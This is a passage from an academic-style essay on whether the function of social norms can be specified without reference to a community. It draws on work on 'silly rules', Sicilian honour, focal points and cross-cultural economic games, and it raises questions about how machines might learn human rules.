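Some rules that look useless may help a group indirectly. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if following it gives someone else a direct material payoff, as keeping to a speed limit does. They call a rule silly if following it gives nobody else such a payoff. A dress code can count as silly even if breaking it offends onlookers, because offence isn't a material payoff. The people who follow a silly rule don't find it silly, and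 it may mean a great deal to them.

The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Ethnographers found that the men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips the men carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A machine trained to infer the purpose of their work might keep the steps that make an arrow fly well and drop the rest. But the other Awá mock the one man who makes his arrows with bright feathers and much longer shafts. Bright feathers belong on ornaments for religious rituals and are linked to the world of spirits. However, this man is also the only one who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village, so the mockery may not be only about arrows.

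Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to find out what a group might gain from such rules. In each interaction, two members, a potential victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who may break a rule. Some members are punishers, who punish every violation they see as bystanders, and the rest never punish. Punishers lose a small amount, c, in every interaction to signal that they are punishers. The outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

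Members can leave the group at any time for a payoff of 0. Those who leave never return, because they learn nothing new outside. Ignoring c, membership has a positive expected payoff if more than half the members are punishers, but nobody knows the true share. Each member estimates the chance that the next bystander is a punisher as α/(α + β), where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers they have seen, each added to a starting value that reflects their initial belief.

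Silly rules add interactions without replacing important ones. If 90 per cent of interactions involve silly rules, then for every interaction with something at stake, a member has nine harmless chances to see who punishes violations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when signalling does not reduce payoffs, the loss from members' remaining uncertainty approaches zero as the share of silly interactions approaches 100 per cent.

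When signalling has a cost, the result depends on how much members still have to learn. The simulations used 1,000 groups of 100 agents in each setting.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Starting belief (punishers : non-punishers) | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | 30 : 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often as the cost of signalling rises |
| Members lose confidence without good reason | 60% | 1.2 : 0.8 | If signalling is cheap, groups survive more often and keep more members |
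| Enforcement really declines | 40% | 1.2 : 0.8 | If signalling is cheap, groups collapse sooner |

In the settled group, silly rules only reduce payoffs. With 60 per cent punishers, being the victim in an important interaction is worth 0.2 on average, and each member is the victim half the time, so an important interaction is worth 0.1 to each member. A punisher loses c in every interaction, important or silly. If c is 0.02 and there are no silly rules, she loses 0.02 per important interaction. With nine silly interactions for every important one, she loses 0.2, twice what she gains. If c is 0.0005, that loss falls to 0.005.

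The shock to confidence leaves the average estimate at 60 per cent but makes it easier to change. A member who starts from 1.2 : 0.8 and meets one non-punisher lowers her estimate to 40 per cent, below the point at which membership is worthwhile. If she starts from 30 : 20, the same encounter lowers it only to about 59 per cent. Silly interactions let a member whose confidence has been shocked correct a bad first impression before she has lost much. About 75 per cent of the groups with 90 per cent silly interactions still existed after 250 important interactions per member, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising.

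Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted a group's quick collapse as a success when enforcement had really declined, because its members were better off outside. They judge a group by what its members gain, which meets Hempel's demand for an independent criterion. By that measure, a group can last a long time and still be working badly.

The model assumes that anyone who punishes violations enforces every rule, so a bystander who objects to a bare head shows that she would also object to theft. If the people who care about dress are not the people who would stop a thief, silly rules don't provide this information and could give members false confidence. The model also doesn't explain where the rules come from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that all human societies are likely to develop silly rules for good functional reasons, but they set the number of silly rules in their simulations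 themselves. The simulations therefore show that silly rules have a benefit, but they don't include the feedback loop.

### Silly rules as practice

Silly rules may also help a group learn how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), using artificial agents that learned by trial and error. Each population had 12 agents, and 8 at a time played episodes of 1,000 steps in a small two-dimensional world. They ate berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth only 1 point to that agent. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it could hardly learn which colour was poisonous. Agents could also zap one another with a beam. The agent that fired lost 20 points,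 and the agent it hit lost 35.

The experiment had three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent by making it appear a different colour to the others, and any agent that zapped a marked one gained a net 15 points. In the third, eating a harmless berry also marked an agent. Each zap still reduced the group's total, by 20 points if the target was marked and by 55 if it was not.

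Agents learned to avoid the poison with either set of rules, but never without rules. After the early stages, groups with rules also earned more in total than groups without them, even counting losses from punishment. Groups with the extra, silly taboo earned significantly more than those with only the useful taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for ten comparisons.

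Köster and colleagues attribute the gain to a difference between enforcing a taboo and complying with one. Chasing and zapping a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives agents more practice. Agents have to learn to avoid each colour of forbidden berry separately, but they learn this more easily when punishment is quick and reliable. In the populations with one taboo, more punishment early on was strongly correlated with less time spent poisoned later (−0.79). In those with two, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant, although these populations punished more and were poisoned less overall.

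The advantage in total earnings didn't last. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), suggests that the burden of keeping up a useless rule may have cancelled it out, or that agents became too cautious in their movements. The settled groups in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model gained nothing from silly rules either. Both studies therefore find that silly rules help while members still have something to learn about enforcement, and are a burden afterwards.

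The useful taboo in this experiment solves neither a coordination problem nor a cooperation problem. Berries were plentiful, so an agent that avoided poison helped only itself. By Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, the taboo would count as silly. Köster and colleagues call it important because it directly affects welfare. Like the custom of adding ash to maize, it lets its followers benefit from knowledge they don't have.

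Köster and colleagues supplied the taboos and the reward for punishing, and they warn that a benefit to groups doesn't show why silly rules evolved. Other researchers have proposed that such rules signal group membership with little effort, or that people pass them on along with useful rules because they can't tell them apart. Köster and colleagues doubt that this accounts for how many silly rules there are, but these explanations could be true alongside theirs.

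### Asking what each rule is for

If either study is right, a dress code may have no function of its own even though the system of enforced rules it belongs to has one. F returns nothing for the dress code alone, because following the code is a burden and gives nobody a material benefit. But F may include the whole system, because members do better with it than without it. Many other systems with different dress codes would benefit members as much, so an observer can't infer anything about what people wear from the system's function.

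A learner that asks what each rule is for may find no purpose and wrongly conclude that there is no rule, as a machine might with the smoked feathers. Or it may invent a purpose and act on it, for instance by replacing the smoke with a better preservative.

Ignoring function altogether also leads to mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that important rules are likely to vary between places only for a reason, while silly rules can vary for any reason or none. A machine that treats them alike will expect too much variety in speeding rules and too little in dress codes. When it can't follow every rule, it will also relax them all equally, although people would rather it gave up the silly ones.

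To make that choice, the machine has to identify which rules are silly, and putting ash in the maize pot would look silly to anyone who didn't know about niacin. Dropping a rule that really is silly may also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, would give people fewer chances to see whether anyone still enforces the rules that matter.

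## The objection that norms define the problems they solve

An observer can count minutes, collisions and cases of pellagra without knowing anything about a community's norms, but honour is harder to measure. In 1990, Bicchieri gave the example of revenge in Sicily. Until not long before, a man who had "dishonoured" someone's daughter or sister had to marry her or be killed, to restore her family's honour. Taking money was not revenge, so nobody would have accepted it or thought of offering it. An outsider might think that money would have worked as well when a marriage was impossible, and without any deaths.

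Bicchieri argued that people in these circumstances had no means of identifying honour except the norms of revenge. Her example suggests a general argument against community-free specifications:

1. To say that a norm's function is to solve a problem, one must say what counts as solving it.
2. For many norms, only concepts such as honour, respect or a fair share can pick out the state in which the problem is solved.
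3. The community's own norms fix how those concepts apply.
4. So the function of those norms has no community-free specification.

The conclusion follows from the premises. In Sicily the problem is solved when the family has its honour back, and only the norms of revenge determine when that is. Saying that these norms exist to restore honour uses the norms to explain themselves, like saying that the snack queue exists to stop people from pushing in. The argument doesn't cover every norm. In the care home's corridor, the problem is solved when people meet without colliding, and we don't need a norm to define a collision.

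Bicchieri herself drew a weaker conclusion, that theorists often can't rank norms by how well they achieve an objective, because a norm defines the objective. This doesn't undermine her own theory, which describes norms in terms of preferences and expectations, since people can have preferences about honour as easily as about money. The argument is a problem only for someone who wants to say what the norm is for without mentioning honour.

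### What people aim at and what keeps a norm going

Premise 1 is hard to deny, but "solved" can mean either that people have got what they were aiming at or that the norm has had the effect that keeps it going. Only that effect is the norm's function, and the people who follow the norm may know nothing about it. Cooks who add ash to maize think they are following tradition. If the custom lasts because it prevents pellagra, a doctor can judge whether it is working without knowing what the cooks consider a well-made dish.

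Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, sorts explanations of norms by how they relate to the point of view of the people who comply. Evolutionary explanations take an outside view, since selection can spread a norm for reasons unrelated to why anyone feels bound by it. Explanations based on what she calls social rationality take the followers' own view, in which people comply because they think they ought to and because the norm expresses their identity and their relationships to others. Rational choice theory appeals to incentives, such as praise or exclusion, that are incidental to whatever people think is good about the norm.

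The economist Amartya Sen regarded the three kinds of explanation as complementary. Anderson agrees but argues that the incentives depend on the followers' view. Someone has to do the praising and excluding, and a purely self-interested person often wouldn't bother.

If she is right, an outside account of Sicilian revenge could be right about its function and still leave out part of the explanation. Perhaps revenge persisted because it protected families, but it could protect them only because men there cared about honour and knew what it required. Honour would then be part of the mechanism, even if the function was protection.

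### Honour as deterrence

Premise 2 fails for revenge if someone can describe what revenge achieves without using the concept of honour. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen made the best-known attempt in *Culture of Honor* (1996). They started from the fact that a thief can drive off a herd in one night but can't carry away a field of wheat. Where the state is too weak to protect herders, a herder's best protection is a reputation for hitting back hard.

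Suppose that a thief would gain 10 from stealing some sheep and lose 30 from any retaliation. He steals only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below one third. The owner loses 5 by retaliating and doesn't get the sheep back, so an owner who thinks only about this theft won't retaliate. Thieves who know this will come back. An owner known to retaliate even at a loss will rarely have to. An insult lets others test him at little risk, so he can't safely ignore it.

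Revenge therefore has a function that an outsider can describe, which is to make potential thieves believe that the chance of retaliation is at least one third. This description assumes that the sheep belong to someone, but the outsider could replace "owner" with "the person who tends the sheep".

Deterrence explains why codes of honour should be common where wealth is easy to steal and courts are weak, why small insults provoke violence, and why the response has to be public. It also explains why a man who thinks revenge is wrong may take it anyway, since a family that lets an injury pass becomes an easy target. Nisbett and Cohen applied the theory to the American South, where herders from the borderlands of Britain and from Ulster had settled. White men there killed one another more often than white men in the North, and the difference lay mainly in killings that grew out of arguments.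 Other researchers have since disputed the link between herding and homicide in the county figures.

But deterrence doesn't explain why money would not have counted in Sicily. It gives a reason to refuse only small payments, which a rich man could easily afford. A payment of 30 would deter the thief as much as a beating that is as bad for him as losing 30, and it would also compensate the victim. In medieval Iceland, feuding families often settled killings with payments. The theory also has trouble explaining the other Sicilian remedy, marrying the daughter, which is no penalty for a man who wants to marry her. Some Sicilian couples eloped precisely to force their parents to consent.

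Sheep and weak courts also don't imply that a woman's affair injures her brother. In the corridor, an observer only has to choose between left and right, but a game of thieves and herders doesn't specify which acts could count as an insult or which remedies could settle one. An observer who knew that the purpose of revenge was deterrence would still have to learn almost all of its content from the Sicilians.

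Southern codes of honour outlasted the open range and the weak courts. Nisbett and Cohen suggested that such a code can sustain itself, because once everyone expects a man to respond to an insult, he looks weak if he ignores it. In that case, protecting herds may explain how the code began but not why it continues.

So premise 2 is too strong, because concepts other than honour can also identify something revenge achieves. But honour may still be the only concept that can distinguish the Sicilian code from other codes that deter equally well.

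### Actions that exist only within a practice

The argument looks stronger when norms create the actions that cause the problem. People can throw a ball or swing a piece of wood outside a game of baseball, but they cannot steal a base. The philosopher John Rawls used this example in 1955 to distinguish two ways of thinking about rules. Some rules sum up past decisions. After a few hard cases, for example, a person might decide never to tell the dying what illness they have. People could be dying, and others could tell them so, without any such rule. Other rules, such as those of baseball, define a practice, and some actions are possible only within that practice.

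John Searle called rules of the second kind constitutive and contrasted them with regulative rules, which govern behaviour that could exist anyway. Without the constitutive rules of chess, players would just be pushing pieces of wood around a board. But the custom of saying "j'adoube" before touching a piece one doesn't intend to move regulates a game that already exists.

Charles Taylor, in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, extended Searle's idea to practices without clearly defined rules. People can break off negotiations, or bargain in bad faith, only if they already see themselves as separate parties who are free to agree or refuse. He contrasted this with reports of the traditional Japanese village, where social life depended on unanimous decisions and villagers discussed and adjusted their differences. If two distinct parties had formed, each trying to outvote the other or get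 the best terms for itself, the villagers would have considered their consensus broken. Taylor concluded that the village lacked this sort of bargaining itself, not just the words for it.

Feelings raise the same difficulty. Someone hiding out of shame and someone hiding from an armed pursuer are doing different things, though an observer might see the same movements. Taylor argued that one can explain shame only by using other concepts that depend on shame. Outsiders can learn these concepts only by entering into the way of life, at least in imagination.

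This affects the specification F, which needs a list of actions and payoffs. The material game can include raised hands but not votes, because an observer can count votes reliably only after accepting the institution that makes raised hands count as votes. Payoffs can also depend on a practice. The political scientist Russell Hardin explained the committees of the US Congress as a coordination convention, because no member gains by trying to work around them alone. Anderson replied that this assumes members want to pass laws, an aim they have because of their role. Purely self-interested members might just collect their salaries.

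Peter Winch, whose *The Idea of a Social Science* appeared in 1958, held that an observer must identify an action correctly before trying to explain it, which means seeing how it fits into a way of life. His main example, in a 1964 essay, was magic among the Azande of central Africa. According to Lagerspetz and Ahlskog in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, he denied that belief in witchcraft was a primitive substitute for science and wanted to start from how the people concerned understood themselves. Someone who assumed that magic was meant to produce better harvests would judge it a failure, and might have misunderstood what it was.

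Émile Durkheim had instead recommended explaining social life by deeper causes that the participants are unaware of, in a passage that Banaji (1970) quotes from Winch's book. Claims about a norm's function are often explanations of this kind. In *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, Pettit (2000) found Winch persuasive about individual people but thought that none of his claims about society as a whole was well established. If Pettit is right, an observer may need a community's concepts to tell that someone is voting, but still be able to study what voting does for the community without relying on the voters' account of it.

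Rawls's own distinction supports this reply. A batter can't ask for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion, but anyone can ask whether baseball would be better if batters were allowed four. A rule within a practice and the practice as a whole may need different descriptions. Explaining that the ban on forged votes protects the vote requires the concept of a vote. But voting as a whole lets people who disagree decide what to do without fighting, and an outsider can tell whether they fight without using that concept.

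Taylor's village shows the limits of this reply. Suppose fifty households must decide where to dig an irrigation ditch, and thirty prefer one route while twenty prefer another. In a community that votes, a count of thirty to twenty settles the matter. In the village, the same count would be a sign that something had gone wrong. The two communities share a material problem, since both need a ditch and enough people to dig it, and an observer could measure how much water reaches the fields in each. But the village and the voters would disagree about whether the count had ended the dispute.

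Even Winch allowed for some common ground. *Synopsis of Winch* quotes his advice to extend our own idea of what makes sense until it has room for the Zande category of magic. He thought every conception of human life involved certain limiting notions, including birth and death. An observer can start from these, because every community has to deal with them somehow, but can't infer from them how any one community does so.

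### How people settle on the same solution

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked how people coordinate when they can't communicate. He found that they often choose whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. Many of his students, asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, chose noon at Grand Central Terminal, even though meeting there was no better than meeting anywhere else.

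What stands out depends on how people describe their options. Suppose two people each pick one of four squares, three blue and one red, and win a prize if they pick the same one. If both notice the colours, and each expects the other to, they can both pick red and win every time. If neither can see the difference, each picks at random and they win one time in four. The odds are the same if only one of them can see it, because the other still picks at random.

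Bicchieri applied this to the dropped telephone call. The payoffs are the same as those of the two friends who preferred different restaurants. The first caller does best if the two take turns, and the other person does best if the first caller rings again. Bicchieri treats each arrangement as a separate norm with its own expectations. A rule that the younger person rings back could also settle who calls but, like the red square, it helps only if both people have it in mind and know that they do.

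Two sensible rules can each work when people share them but fail when each person follows a different one. Suppose an older woman phones a younger man and the call is cut off. If she thinks the original caller should ring back and he thinks the younger person should, both ring and get an engaged tone. If each holds the other's rule instead, both wait.

The case does not support premise 2, because anyone can tell when the call has resumed without knowing either rule. But an outsider can't work out from the payoffs which fact about the callers will decide who rings. The community's norms may settle that, and the outsider would have to learn them. So focal points limit what someone can predict from a norm's function, but they don't prevent anyone from stating that function.

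A fair share is less straightforward. In another of Schelling's questions, two people had to divide $100 by each writing down a claim, and got nothing if the claims came to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. Suppose a family leaves £100 for two workers who cared for their father, one for 30 hours and the other for 10. Dividing the money equally per worker gives them £50 each, while dividing it equally per hour gives them £75 and £25. If the first worker claims £75 and the second claims £50, the total is £125, and under Schelling's rule they would get nothing, although both asked only for an equal share.

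A theorist can still say what a norm of fair division is for without using the concept of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley considered two people who repeatedly want different things. They can try to sway each other with threats and promises each time, or agree in advance to take turns. On this view, the rule spares them the bargaining, which an observer could measure in hours of argument. But if they think a division is unfair, they may start arguing again, so the observer has to know what they consider fair to predict which divisions would save time.

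### Whose cooperation counts?

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to confess. A code of silence among criminals solves the suspects' problem but makes things worse for the people they go on to rob.

As with the workers who covered up each other's late arrivals, the result of F depends on who counts as a player. Suppose two bakers supply a whole town. Each makes £100 a day if both charge low prices, and £300 if both charge high prices. If one undercuts the other, he makes £500 and the other makes nothing. These are the trolley payoffs multiplied by 100, so a norm against undercutting can be stable for the same reason as restocking between permanent colleagues. High prices cost the town's customers £500 a day in total. F therefore includes the norm if only the bakers count as players, but not if the customers do too.

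One way to choose the group without asking the community is to count everyone the norm affects. That is a reasonable standard for judging norms but a poor theory of what they do. It would imply that the cartel's norm and the code of silence have no cooperative function, when their usefulness to insiders may be what keeps them going. The sociologist James Coleman held that norms emerge where one person's activity affects others who get no compensation for it. The bakers' customers fit that description, but they have no norm that protects them. Evidently, the people affected must also be able to do something about it.

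If a function has to explain why a norm persists, the relevant group is the people whose gains keep the norm going. Who those people are is a question of cause and effect, and the town's norms don't decide the answer. An investigator could find out whether the cartel would survive if the bakers stopped profiting from it, or if it cost the customers twice as much.

Norms of partiality are a harder case, because even the losers may seem to gain. Bicchieri reports Ullmann-Margalit's view that the stronger party still needs the weaker one's cooperation and gets it through threats and promises. Suppose a tenant gets 2 if he accepts a landlord's terms and 1 if he refuses and the landlord punishes him, but would get 5 if he could farm the land undisturbed. The terms leave him better off than punishment would, but worse off than farming undisturbed. An observer who takes the threat for granted will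 conclude that a norm of obeying landlords benefits everyone.

Caste norms help create the group itself. Rules about whom one may eat with and marry separate people into castes, and members of a caste may then lend to one another and find one another work. Saying that these rules exist to help the group cooperate therefore assumes a group that the rules have made. This circularity may be less serious than it looks, because a norm can cause a fact without being part of its description. An observer can identify the groups by recording who eats with whom and who lends to whom, without knowing the rules that produced them.

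Different records can produce different clusters. For example, people may lend to a wider group than they marry into. Anderson describes a criterion from the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who define a community as an institution that is hard to enter or leave and in which people are not anonymous. Such communities tend to favour insiders and give up some gains from trading with strangers. But a landowner and his labourers may deal with each other every day, know each other well and find it hard to leave. By this criterion they could belong to one community, even though under their norms they belong to different castes. An outsider who applies a criterion consistently will not always identify the group that people there mean by "we".

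A caste system may also persist without anyone's gains sustaining it. In a 1976 paper, the economist George Akerlof described a system in which anyone who breaks the caste rules becomes an outcast, and so does anyone who deals with an outcast. As with the towels folded into triangles, each person then has a reason to obey even if everyone would be better off without the rules. In that case, no group's cooperation explains the norm.

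### Can a community misjudge its own problem?

According to premise 3, norms fix how concepts such as honour apply. In 1965 a man in Alcamo, Sicily, abducted and raped seventeen-year-old Franca Viola. He expected her to marry him, which under Italian law would have cleared him. She refused, with her father's support, and a court sent him to prison. She is often credited with saying that the man who does such things loses his honour, not the woman who suffers them. Parliament abolished the law in 1981.

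If the norms of revenge and marriage alone had determined what honour was, this remark would have been a misuse of the word. Yet people understood it, and many came to agree. A defender of premise 3 could answer that Viola was relying on the community's other norms, such as those condemning cruelty. This is plausible, but it changes the argument. If people also apply "honour" to paying debts, keeping promises and protecting guests, an observer could learn something about honour from those cases and then use it to explain revenge. The explanation would not be circular, because revenge would no longer be the only evidence of what honour is, but it would not be community-free either, because it would still depend on the community's norms.

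The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi takes a similar position in *Critique of Forms of Life* (2014). She regards forms of life, such as the modern family, as attempts to solve problems that earlier norms and solutions have already shaped. One of her examples comes from Hegel's account of poverty in a society where people expect one another to live by their own work. Someone without work there lacks both food and the standing that comes from earning a living. Charity doesn't solve his problem, because it gives him food but not that standing. Similarly, money could compensate a Sicilian family without restoring its honour.

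But Jaeggi denies that a problem is whatever people take it to be. If everyone is supposed to live by working and there isn't enough work, the arrangement fails by its own standard, even if people misjudge the problem and blame the unemployed for being lazy. Taylor likewise thought that people's interpretations of themselves can be confused or partly wrong, and that a good explanation should correct them. Winch did not defend everything called magic. According to a reply that shares the title of his 1964 essay, *Understanding a Primitive Society*, he thought the magical practices of his own society were irrational.

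These arguments weaken premise 3, since a norm that can be misapplied or criticised from within doesn't settle every question about its own concepts. They give less support to specifying a norm's function without reference to a community, because Jaeggi's critic finds the fault in a society by starting from what its members already claim to be doing. A critic who ignored those claims might notice that people are hungry but miss that they have also lost standing.

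### How far the objection reaches

The argument affects norms with little or no material result much more than norms with a material result that almost anyone would recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises an example of the second kind, Akerlof's analysis of sharecropping. A landlord who pays a fixed wage gives workers no reason to do more than the minimum. Paying them with a share of the crop rewards effort, so they produce more. An outsider can measure that increase by weighing the harvest, without knowing the local norms.

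| Norm | Result an outsider can describe | What the observer must learn from the community |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping right in a corridor | People pass without colliding | Which side they use |
| Ringing back after a dropped call | The call resumes | Which fact about the callers decides who rings |
| Sharecropping | A larger harvest | What share people will accept |
| Taking revenge | Fewer thefts and attacks | What counts as an injury, and what settles it |
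| Not forging votes | None for the ban alone; for voting as a whole, a decision without a fight | What a valid vote is, and whether outvoting a minority ends the dispute |
| Eating only with one's own caste | Perhaps more lending and help among those who eat together | Whom people regard as members |
| Letting the long-standing resident choose the channel, if the aim is to honour her | None | What would honour her |

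The objection fails for the first three norms. An observer has to learn some details from the community, but can say what each norm achieves without mentioning them. The objection succeeds against the custom of honouring the resident, because the custom would have nothing to achieve without the viewers' idea of honour. Revenge, voting and caste fall in between. An outsider can describe something each one does, but that description would fit many other norms, including some that the people concerned would reject.

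The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argue that norms make people accountable to one another, and that this is partly how practices acquire social meaning. An observer can state this more general function without mentioning any particular community's norms. But it applies as much to a custom of honouring the resident as to a custom of ignoring her, so knowing it doesn't help anyone tell which custom a home has.

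The table also rests on the assumption that people in different places see the same problem when they face the same material game. Experimenters can test that assumption by giving people in different societies the same choices and the same amounts of money.

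## The same game played in different societies

*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describes how twelve field researchers ran the same bargaining game, the ultimatum game, in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in the late 1990s. In this game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. Each pair played once, without knowing each other's identity, for roughly a day's wages or more.

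An outsider can describe this game entirely in terms of money. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. University students instead offer 40 to 45 per cent on average and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

Results varied much more across the fifteen societies than among students in different countries. Mean offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to well over half.

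| Society | Mean offer | Offers refused | Everyday practice that may explain the play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (the experimenter invented these offers) | Dividing a whale into set portions |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Sharing meat equally among households |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Gifts that put the receiver in debt |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | Gifts that put the receiver in debt |
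| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | Little sharing outside the family |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | Sharing meat for fear of gossip and exclusion |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little sharing outside the family |

The comparisons in the last column are plausible, but such parallels are easy to find once the results are known. The Aché and the Hadza both hunt and share meat. If the Hadza had made high offers, a theorist could have cited their sharing as the reason.

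Two broader features of a society together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in mean offers between societies. One was how far people's livelihood depended on cooperating outside the immediate family, and the other combined trade, settlement size and political complexity. An outsider could judge both without knowing what anyone there considers fair, which is encouraging for specifying the function of norms without reference to the community. However, the researchers ranked the societies on most of these features by standing in a line and swapping places until nobody needed to move. They also couldn't tell whether trade had made people more generous or generosity had led to more trade.

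Language was a good guide to which people played alike in some societies but not in others. In Conambo, Ecuador, the Achuar and the Quichua often intermarry, and the researcher paired players from the two at random, so proposers from both faced the same chance of refusal. Yet the Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25. In Mongolia, Torguuds and Kazakhs played alike despite deep differences in culture and history. Among the Tsimane, the best predictor of a person's offer was the person's village.

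### The harambee game

People in some of the societies also played a public goods game. Among the Orma, herders in Kenya, four players each received the same sum and decided how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubled the fund and divided it equally among the four, so each coin contributed returned half a coin to every player, including the contributor. The four earned the most as a group if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned more by keeping their own money.

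The Orma immediately called this "the harambee game". A harambee is a collection that households make for something the community needs, such as a school or a road. The 24 players contributed 58 per cent of their money on average. All of them gave something, and a quarter gave everything.

The Orma expect richer households to give more in a harambee. Richer players also gave more in the public goods game, although everyone started with the same sum. Wealth made no difference to what the Orma offered in the ultimatum game, which they didn't liken to a harambee. This suggests that they treated the public goods game as a harambee, since players who were simply more generous when rich would have given more in both games.

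The evidence for this is weaker than it first seems. Henrich and colleagues tested for an effect of wealth within societies in twelve data sets and found one only here. If wealth never mattered and each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, twelve independent tests would produce at least one 46 per cent of the time. The match with the harambee rule makes chance a less likely explanation, but the sample was small, with only 24 players.

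If the result is sound, it supports premise 3 of the objection, that a community's norms fix how a concept such as a fair share applies. An outsider who knew only the game would probably have guessed that a fair contribution was the same for everyone. A description of the game would have to include how many cattle people had at home to state the rule the Orma seem to have followed. The result doesn't support premise 2, that only such concepts can pick out a solution, because the experimenter could describe the problem and count what the players gained by contributing without having heard of a harambee.

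### Refusing a generous offer

Many Au and Gnau proposers offered more than half the money, and responders refused these offers about as often as low ones. Henrich and colleagues connect this to gift-giving in Melanesia. Accepting a gift there, even one nobody asked for, strongly obliges the recipient to repay it. The giver may demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support. Someone with unpaid debts also loses status, so people often turn down very large gifts.

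Suppose a responder is offered 60 coins out of 100, and the obligation that comes with them feels as bad as losing 70. Accepting is then worth −10, compared with 0 for refusing. A smaller offer with a smaller obligation might be worth taking. A larger offer can therefore be worse for this responder, even though it is always better in the material game.

Yet the players were anonymous, so no giver could have collected the debt. Perhaps people who grow up with such gifts come to dislike accepting large ones, even when no one can ask them to repay. The researcher didn't interview the Au and Gnau players afterwards, and some may have refused because they distrusted a stranger's generosity.

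An outsider can still say that every refusal left two people with less money. Calling a refusal a failed attempt to cooperate also assumes that the responder wanted the money on those terms. If Henrich and colleagues are right about the gifts, their account further supports premise 3, because the same 60 coins would be a fair or even generous share in one place and a burden in another.

### Punishing people who contribute more

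*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a public goods game played by 1,120 students in sixteen cities. Groups of four played ten rounds together. In each round every student received 20 tokens, and each token put in the common fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

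In one version, students could punish one another after seeing what everyone had given, spending 1 token to take 3 from someone else. In earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe, this option had always raised contributions, because people used it against those who gave little. Students in all sixteen cities punished low contributors by similar amounts. But in some cities, they punished people who had given as much as they had, or more, about as heavily as they punished low contributors.

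The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in the three cities with the least punishment of this kind and the three with the most.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Herrmann and colleagues called punishment "antisocial" when the person punished had contributed at least as much as the punisher. They could apply this definition everywhere without asking the students anything, but it covers some odd cases. If two members of a group give 20 tokens each, a third gives 6 and a fourth gives 5, it counts as antisocial for the fourth to punish the third, even though the fourth may have wanted the third to give more.

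Revenge probably explains much of the rest. Students didn't know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was a high contributor. In the combined data from all sixteen cities, students who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next, though the effect was clear in only some cities when Herrmann and colleagues analysed them separately. Other students may have wanted to get ahead, since each token spent on punishment takes three from the other person. Others may have resented being shown up, or thought that everybody should give about the same. A student who punishes for that last reason is enforcing a norm, unlike one who is trying to get ahead, but the record of tokens would look the same.

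Students punished high contributors less in countries where people disapproved more strongly of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and in countries with a stronger rule of law. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that where people cooperate mainly within close networks, students may have seen the three strangers they played with as outsiders. The four people the experimenters put together may therefore not have regarded themselves as a group.

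These experiments count against premise 2, at least for problems of this kind. Success is measured in tokens, so anyone can see that the groups in Boston solved the problem better than the groups in Athens. But the experiments raise a difficulty for an observer who hopes to identify norms by assuming that penalties protect cooperation, because that assumption would have been wrong about a large share of the penalties in Muscat.

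### Telling Maasai players that a game is about osotua

In the studies so far, researchers had to guess the players' ideas about the game from how they played. The anthropologist Lee Cronk deliberately changed those ideas in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (2007), a study of fifty games with Maasai men in Kenya. Both players began with 100 shillings, about a day's wage. The first could give any part of his money to the second, Cronk tripled the gift, and the second could return as much as he liked.

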